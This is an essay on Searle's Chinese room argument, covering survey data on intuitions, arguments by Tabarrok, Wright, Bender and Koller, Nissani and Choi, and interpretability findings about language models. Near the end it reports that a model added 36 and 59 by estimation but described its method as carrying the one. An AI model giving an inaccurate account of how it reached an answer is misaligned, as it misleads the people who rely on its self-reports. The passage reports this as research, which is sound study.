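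The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They think it uses the wrong kind of computation, because brains work as networks and not by applying rules to symbols. But they object that Searle's argument exploits our ignorance of how thought and meaning work. So someone can accept Searle's conclusion about the room and still think the story gives us no good reason for it.

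If Searle is right that symbols lack the physical powers of electromagnetic waves, the comparison fails. But that reply now relies on his general view of what symbols can do, which computationalists reject, rather than on our intuitions about the room.

The comparison is also weak because we already know that light is an electromagnetic wave. Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves and found that it matched the measured speed of light, and Heinrich Hertz later produced and detected invisible electromagnetic waves. Computationalists have had no comparable success, so the luminous room gives us no reason to expect that they will also be right.

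Even before Hertz's experiments, it would have been a mistake to count the dark room against Maxwell, because his theory implied that the slow waves made by a hand-waved magnet would be invisible. Computationalism likewise implies that a visitor to the Chinese room would see only a man and some paper. If we would see this whether or not there is understanding in the room, then finding it hard to see any there is a weak objection to computationalism.

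### Doubt in both directions

Critics usually direct these doubts at people who say that the room understands nothing, but the doubts also apply to the opposite judgment. If we can't imagine four million volumes well enough to rule out understanding among them, we can't confirm it by imagining them either, so someone who finds it obvious that the whole system understands Chinese is in no better position than Searle.

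People can be too ready to credit a machine with understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA worked mostly by turning a person's sentences back into questions, and he was dismayed at how readily some users felt that it understood them. Fluent answers may lead us to see a mind where there is none, though we may also overlook a mind because the room runs slowly and on paper.

The two judgments need not be equally doubtful, though. If your bathroom scale reads low, you can't trust it when it puts you just under a weight limit, but you can when it puts you over. Similarly, if we are biased against minds made of paper, the judgment that the room doesn't understand is less trustworthy than the judgment that it does. But we don't know whether this bias is stronger than the opposite one. People who say the room understands have usually been thinking about its excellent Chinese, while those who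 disagree have usually been thinking about the man.

Paul Thagard, a philosopher of cognitive science, proposed in 2013 that for every thought experiment in philosophy there is an equal and opposite one. David Cole's story about conscious neurons is a good opposite for the Chinese room. In both, those who carry out the steps see no sign of any understanding beyond their own. We tend to believe Searle's operator that there is none, even though we know Cole's neurons would be wrong to conclude the same.

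The "every" in Thagard's remark is probably too strong. The paradox of the village barber has no opposite, because anyone can check the contradiction in it. Two opposed stories also don't always deserve equal weight. But the remark is good advice for stories that depend on a reaction. If a similar story produces the opposite reaction, we need a reason to trust one reaction over the other. Searle has such a reason, since he thinks that neurons have causal powers that paper lacks. That reason then has to support his conclusion, and the reaction adds little.

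Dismissing all intuitions about strange cases also weakens the best arguments against Searle. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be as wrong about his own experience as Joe, the man whose neurons surgeons are replacing with chips. This is also a judgment about someone nobody has ever met. Chalmers gives more argument for it than most people give for their verdict on the room, but anyone who dismisses all such intuitions cannot rely on it.

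### Can we at least trust the man?

Searle has a good reply to much of this. He asks us to imagine what the room would be like for him, which is fairly easy. Anyone who has looked at a page in an unfamiliar script knows roughly how he would feel. However many volumes he had, he would still be matching shapes after ten minutes or 6,300 years. His report that he understands no Chinese doesn't seem to depend on anyone's ability to imagine a vast system.

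Larry Hauser thinks the man in the room could be wrong even about whether he understands Chinese. According to the encyclopedia, Hauser objected in 2002 that Searle infers from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" that he really understands nothing. Hauser calls this a Cartesian bias. Descartes found that he could clearly imagine himself existing without his body and inferred that he could exist without it, which doesn't follow. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but Hauser sees no guarantee of this, so the man might understand Chinese without the usual awareness of it.

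Sincere reports of this kind can be wrong. Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they correctly guess where a light is far more often than chance would predict. But we know about this ability because their guesses are right, and the man shows nothing similar. If someone asks him in Chinese to point to the hamburger, he can't do it, and Kaernbach's participants, who had learned a set of rules by heart, gave no sign of tacitly knowing what the rules were about. He does give correct answers in Chinese, but following the rules would produce them whether or not he understood them.

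The encyclopedia also describes a stranger case that raises a harder question for Searle. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly say 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about the sum of 10 and 14. If this happened all the time and your answers were always right, many of us would hesitate to say that you didn't understand the questions. Perhaps, then, the feeling of understanding is less important than Searle supposes. Terry Horgan disagrees. He wrote in 2013 that the real moral of the Chinese room is that a mind's states can be about things in their own right only if some of them have a conscious character. The man in the room doesn't help us decide between these views, because he lacks both the feeling of understanding Chinese and the ability to use the language.

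So it is reasonable to believe the man, as most computationalists do. But if Searle then judges directly that the whole system understands nothing, he is again relying on a judgment that Dennett and Pinker have given us some reason to doubt.

### What people say about the room

Surveys can at least measure how common Searle's verdict is. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed academic philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey questions* lists the question as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. This question was compulsory for about a sixth of those and optional for the rest, and about 1,030 answered it.

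Among those who answered, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 15% gave another answer. The split was much the same among those who didn't choose the question themselves, so it doesn't seem to come from enthusiasts seeking the question out.

The survey question doesn't specify who or what is supposed to understand. A philosopher who took it to be about the man should answer "doesn't understand" even if she believes that the program creates a second mind. Most respondents probably took it to be about the room as a whole, but we can't tell how many. Respondents could also deny that the room understands without denying that machines can think. In the same survey, 39% of those who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it.

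Among philosophers who said either that the room understands or that it doesn't, 40% of specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science said that it does, compared with 19% of other philosophers. This might be because specialists know more about how minds work, or because people who find computational theories attractive are more likely to enter the field. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, but few atheists would take that difference as evidence that God exists.

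Philosophers' verdicts on the room also correlate with their other views. Those who said that the room understands were less likely to be dualists about consciousness (a correlation of −0.35, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). We would expect this if many respondents based their answers on a theory they already held, in which case their answers would not be independent evidence for that theory.

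People without a philosophical theory might judge the room more reliably, but there is little evidence about how they judge it. *Gender and Philosophical Intuition* (2014), by Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, collected studies in which men and women had judged thought experiments differently, including the Chinese room. A later attempt to repeat the result used two online samples. Participants read the story and rated their agreement with a statement attributing an understanding of the Chinese notes, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In the first sample, of 103 people, men and women both averaged 3.31. In the second, of 80, men averaged 3.66 and women 3.82, which was not a significant difference.

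All these averages are a little below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned slightly towards Searle. But they disagreed widely. The standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average, were between 2.0 and 2.6, and answers spread evenly over the seven points would have given 2. A reader who finds it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese should be surprised by this much disagreement.

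People may be more willing to attribute mental states to other machines. Buckwalter and Stich report a study by Geoffrey Holtzman in which 185 participants imagined a robot with a complete electronic replica of a human brain. When asked whether it could experience love, 79% of the men and 62% of the women said yes, or about 71% overall. We can't compare this directly with the Chinese room, because the participants and the question were different. Still, an electronic replica of a brain is fairly similar to a program that simulates one, and most participants thought the robot could love. Their answers might well change if a man and some paper replaced the electronics, though a computationalist would say that they shouldn't.

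A majority verdict is good evidence about our ordinary concept of understanding. If most competent speakers refuse to apply the word "understand" to the room, a theory that applies it there has departed from ordinary usage, and its supporters should say why. The verdict is much weaker evidence about whether the room understands Chinese. We trust a majority of witnesses to a car accident because they were there and would probably have described the accident differently if it had happened differently. Nobody who answered these surveys has been in the room, and we have no reason to think they would have answered differently if it did understand Chinese.

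## Do working language models change what the room shows?

Searle asked readers to imagine programmers so skilled that the room's answers matched a native speaker's. In 2001 Robert Damper called that assumption science fiction. Language models now hold long conversations in Chinese on almost any subject. Some writers think these programs have settled the debate against Searle. Others think they are the first real Chinese rooms and that his argument applies to them unchanged.

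### What a fluent program is evidence of

A real program can be evidence in a way that an imagined one can't, but it matters which theories it is evidence against. Language models are strong evidence against Descartes's claim, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest humans can.

Working language models don't count against Searle in the same way. He had no objection to weak AI, and he never predicted that programs would stay clumsy.

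Suppose that in 1980 a reader gave computationalism a 40% probability, Searle's view that a program might converse perfectly and understand nothing 40%, and Descartes's view 20%. A fluent program rules out Descartes's view, so she now gives each of the other two 50%. She is more confident in both, but has no new reason to prefer one to the other.

A computationalist could object that the remaining points shouldn't split evenly. If people converse by computing, then some program can converse too, whereas if conversation depends on special powers of the brain, programs might well have fallen short. That seems right, but the objection is weakened by the fact that companies train language models on an enormous amount of text by people who understood what they were writing. A good enough imitation of that text would be fluent whether or not the imitator understood anything.

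### Behind the screen

In April 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Chinese Room Thinks* that science had "decisively answered" Searle's thought experiment. He had looked at answers from a Google language model, and it seemed obvious to him that the computer was reasoning and not just remembering. He compared the Turing test to an orchestra audition where players sit behind a screen so that the judges consider only the music.

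The screen works at an audition because the judges only care about the sound. It wouldn't help them tell a violinist from a very good loudspeaker. Searle wants to know what is behind the screen, and he would say Tabarrok has assumed this doesn't matter.

Tabarrok adds that if you ask an AI whether it understands, it will say yes, just like a person. That answer is no better evidence of understanding than the room's "Of course I know", since the model learned to talk from text written by people, who generally say they understand things.

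He admits that none of these arguments is new. He thinks the stilted output of older computers made it easy to imagine that they differ in kind from us, and that fluent output makes the defects in Searle's argument easier to accept. This is a plausible explanation of how people react to the argument. Many people who tried to imagine the room's perfect Chinese probably pictured something more like ELIZA, and language models have corrected that picture. But a reader who took Searle's stipulation seriously in 1980 was already imagining better conversation than Google's model could produce in 2022, so that model shouldn't have changed her mind.

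In *We Are All Living in Searle’s Chinese Room*, Mishra (2025) suspects that Searle was right, because language models are "Chinese Rooms made manifest" that manipulate symbols without comprehension. Mishra had previously found Douglas Hofstadter's optimism about artificial intelligence compelling.

Tabarrok and Mishra agree that a language model is very like the room. Tabarrok is sure that the model reasons and concludes that the room thinks, while Mishra is sure that shuffling symbols isn't understanding and concludes that the model understands nothing. Both arguments rely on the same similarity, so we need some other reason to choose between their starting assumptions.

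### A map of meanings

Robert Wright, a journalist who first wrote about AI in the 1980s, offers a reason based on how the models work. He described training as trial and error in an interview that Yascha Mounk published in November 2026. The machine receives strings of symbols that are gibberish to it and has to predict the next ones. After each failure, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of connections among its artificial neurons. Once the machine predicts well, Wright says, its mathematics contains "an actual representation of the meaning of words", although nobody told it what any word meant.

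Wright had used this in 2024, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, against Searle's claim that programs have syntax but no semantics. On a graph with deadliness along one axis and speed along the other, we might put a tiger at (10, 10), a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, which is roughly how we would group them if we cared only about those two features. A language model builds a map like this with thousands of dimensions, in which "boot" is near "shoe" and far from "tree". Wright thinks a word's coordinates do a similar job to whatever in your brain holds your knowledge of tigers.

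He recognises that such a map only relates words to other words. It may put "apple" close to "banana" without connecting either to a piece of fruit. He answers that many models can now process images as well. If you point your phone's camera at an apple and ask what it is, the model will tell you, and it can then suggest desserts. He told Shapira in a June 2026 interview, *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, that models with vision leave Searle's argument "dead, dead, dead".

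Wright contrasts these models with Searle's rulebook, which in his view contains only rules for turning one inscrutable string into another, with no meanings in between. The contrast isn't quite fair, because Schank's restaurant program, which Searle started from, already had something that stood for the customer, the order and the bill, and Searle thought this made no difference. If the man ran a language model by hand, which would take him many thousands of years, the map of meanings would be pages of numbers for him to multiply and add. He wouldn't know which row belonged to "tiger". A photograph of an apple would reach him as more numbers, which is what Searle said about the robot's camera.

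However, learned maps do weaken another claim Searle made in 1980, that any intentionality computers seem to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. That was plausible for Schank's program, because his group had typed in what happens in restaurants, but no programmer typed what a tiger is into a language model. Searle's defenders can attribute that intentionality to the millions of people who wrote the training text, but none of those people designed the map or knew they were contributing to one.

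Wright's argument also relies on a definition. He defines understanding as using information-processing structures that are functionally comparable to the ones human brains use when people understand. He leaves out the experience of understanding because we may never be able to tell whether a machine has it. He points out that Searle's original article didn't mention consciousness either, although by 2010 Searle remembered it as showing that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

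The definition has the advantage of giving researchers something to investigate, but it is functionalist, and Searle rejects functionalism. He could agree that a model has structures comparable to ours and still deny that having them is understanding. To refute him, Wright would have to defend the definition with something other than evidence about the models.

### The octopus and the ant

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known defender of the view that language models handle the form of language without its meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict one castaway's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in her place.

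The octopus does well at small talk. Then the other castaway says that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no use to her, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Current language models easily handle requests like this. That doesn't prove that the octopus could, since a model has read a great deal about bears and the octopus has read only two people's messages. But Bender and Koller expected a lack of meaning to show up sooner or later as a bad answer, so improvements in the models count against that expectation. Searle assumes that his room never gives a bad answer, so no improvement in the models could count against his argument.

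Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the octopus failing, is that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across. Someone who has only ever had the words has one side of that relation and can't learn the other from it.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to make a similar point rigorous without mentioning the Chinese room. Suppose two communities, perhaps human beings and intelligent ants, live in such different worlds that they have no concepts in common. Nissani argues that they could still have the same number of concepts and happen to use the same words for them, and that each word could have the same probability of following any given stretch of talk in both languages. A model trained on human text learns only those probabilities. Since they would be the same in the ants' language, nothing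 the model has learned determines whether a word refers to something in our world or in theirs.

One weak point is the claim that the probabilities could match. Nissani defends it by saying that what exists is possible. Our pattern of word use exists, but it doesn't follow that creatures who share none of our concepts could have the same pattern. English contains a lot of arithmetic, for instance, and it is hard to see how the ants could have words that behaved exactly like our number words but weren't about numbers.

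Even if we grant the match, a model's words might still refer to our world. Most of us learned the word "tungsten" from other people and could not pick the metal out of a tray of samples, but we still refer to tungsten because the people we got the word from did. Perhaps the same is true of a model, which got its words from humans and not from ants. Whether a model can borrow reference this way is open to dispute, but the ants don't show that it can't. The argument also applies only to models that learn from text alone, since the two worlds would presumably look different in photographs.

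### A body with something to lose

David Weinberger, a Harvard researcher and former philosophy professor, appeals to life rather than reference in a 2026 MIT Press Reader essay from his book *Beautiful Particulars*. According to CafeF's *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ*, a Vietnamese news report on the essay, he starts from the Chinese room and says that a computer's symbols have only the meaning that an outside consciousness gives them. He contrasts this with burning your hand on a pan, when you feel the pain without interpreting any symbols.

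Weinberger thinks Searle never explained where this difference comes from, and he finds the explanation in Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). We see things in terms of what we are trying to do. An empty jam jar is a cup if we are short of glasses and a flowerpot if we have a cutting to plant. Our plans matter to us because they can fail and because we will die, and Weinberger traces this concern to having a living body. Kiến Thức's *Vì sao AI thông minh nhưng có thể không có ý thức?*, another Vietnamese report, adds his examples of hunger that sends us looking for food and tiredness that makes us rest. A chatbot can write movingly about hunger without ever needing to eat.

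This may be a good reason to doubt that chatbots are conscious, but the Chinese room is an odd starting point for the argument. The man in the room has a living body. He gets hungry, he will die, and he presumably cares about getting out. He has everything Weinberger says a computer lacks, and he still understands no Chinese. Weinberger claims only that a body is necessary, so the man isn't a counterexample. But his ignorance of Chinese can't be due to lacking a body, so we can't learn from it what a body contributes.

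Rejecting Searle's argument doesn't commit anyone to thinking that language models are conscious. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel lists Searle, Bender and Ned Block among the theorists who think conscious AI is far off if it is possible at all, even though Block had been telling Searle since 1980 that his argument fails. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

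### What must the rulebook contain?

Searle said little about what was in the rulebook because he thought it made no difference. Many computationalists think it is crucial, and Block gave them a good example in 1981. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever you type, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and plays back the next line. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they made the list.

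In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates how long the list would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so a table with one reply for each string would need to fit 10<sup>320</sup> replies on every atom.

Choi also argues that such a table could not work even in principle. Someone outside the room can ask in Chinese for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a table would need an entry for each. A finite rulebook can't contain them all, so it must contain a procedure for working out the answer. Choi thinks the same is true of history, geography and the rest of conversation, where people can always ask something new.

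The saving is easy to see with addition. A table of all sums of two numbers below 10,000 has 100 million entries. But a table for adding two single digits, with or without a carried one, has only 200, and with an instruction to move one column to the left and repeat, we can use it to add numbers of any length.

Choi uses this contrast to define knowing. The definition divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of the system's full description. For a table, this ratio shrinks towards zero as the table grows, because every new answer makes the description longer. For a fixed procedure, it increases without limit as the questions get bigger. Choi says that a system that relies on a table memorises and one that uses a fixed procedure knows. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width falls between the two, since handling longer numbers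 takes proportionally more circuitry.

The claim about infinity is weaker than it looks. No native speaker can answer questions about numbers with a trillion digits, and nobody could live long enough to ask one. A room that only has to match a native speaker faces a finite number of questions, so a large enough table could answer them all. Choi accepts that Block's example still seems to work for conversations of limited length, and then relies on the table's absurd size, which is enough for practical purposes. When a real program gives sensible answers to questions nobody has asked before, we can be confident that it isn't looking them up in a complete list. Tabarrok was right that the model he saw was doing more than retrieving stored answers.

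A program can still store some facts rather like entries in a table. Nonzero mentions a model that correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. It seems to have stored the connection in only one direction.

The man in the room can use the general procedure to add Chinese numerals. He follows the 200-entry table, writing one shape under two others and sometimes putting a stroke over the next column, and gets 12,390 for the sum above without knowing that the shapes are numbers. Choi claims that the rulebook must know this, because it contains the computation that generalises, but doesn't claim that the man or the room as a whole does. Choi takes this to refute Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, at least for subjects in which we can specify the correct answers.

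But the refutation defines meaning as whatever arrangement of steps produces correct answers. By that definition, a few lines of code that add numbers know arithmetic. Searle said that his adding machine understands nothing, and he knew that it doesn't look up its sums in a list of all possible ones. He could accept all of Choi's proof and still say that it isn't about understanding.

### Reading the man's scratch paper

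A general procedure need not involve anything we would call a picture of the world. *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson with the reply that the room would understand Chinese if it answered questions by consulting an internal model of how things in the world are related. On this view, we have to find out how a program gets its answers to judge whether it understands, and researchers have begun to do this with language models.

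*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studied one of the company's models. They broke down its internal activity into patterns that tended to occur with recognisable topics, and traced how those patterns influenced one another. In one experiment they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the middle stages of processing, the model used many of the same patterns for all three languages, including one for smallness and one for opposites. The early and late stages differed between the languages.

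The researchers then replaced the pattern for smallness with one for heat, and the model gave the word for "cold" in whichever language they had used for the question. This showed that the smallness pattern affected the model's answer and didn't just occur whenever the model was dealing with small things. The researchers said that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

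In his interview with Shapira, Wright mentions a related finding from Anthropic that roughly the same pattern appears in a model whether it processes the words "Golden Gate Bridge" or a photograph of the bridge.

Kim (2026) argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the room is persuasive because we picture a man with a fixed rulebook whose workings nobody can see into, and that findings like these undermine that picture. Kim cites evidence that models trained on different kinds of data come to arrange their internal representations in similar ways, and that some of a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. Kim doesn't think this proves that models understand, and proposes separating three things that we conflate under the word "understanding": capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own states, and having experiences.

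The separation is useful, though each self-report needs to be checked. Lindsey and colleagues found that their model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total while separately working out its last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

It is less clear that the room has to be as Kim describes it. A model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while it produces replies, much like a printed rulebook. We could even have the man carry out the training, guessing the next symbol and adjusting millions of numbers after each mistake. He would then have made the map of meanings himself and still be unable to read it.

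Suppose researchers like Lindsey's team visited the room while the man was running their model. They could tell from the numbers on his scratch paper that the question was about something small. If they altered the right numbers during his lunch break, he would come back, continue his sums and hand out the Chinese for "cold", with no idea that anything had changed. So the scratch paper can carry information about the subject of a conversation, and control what the room says about it, without the man being able to tell.

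A defender of Searle can accept all of this. A car's fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in the tank and may control a warning light, but it doesn't understand petrol. Searle's claim was about every program, including those with elaborate internal maps. He would say that the visitors understand what the numbers stand for and the room does not. The visitors can reply that changing the numbers had the effect they predicted, so they didn't just read an interpretation into them. But that shows only that the numbers play a certain role in producing the answers, and Searle and the computationalists already disagreed about whether playing such a role is enough for understanding.

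The findings do bear on a different disagreement, about whether a language model only tracks which words tend to follow which in each language or also represents what the words have in common. If it only tracked word sequences, it should handle "small", "petit" and "小" largely separately. Lindsey and colleagues found shared machinery, which is evidence that it represents what the words have in common. The Chinese room could not have provided that evidence, since the man would have handed out the same character either way.
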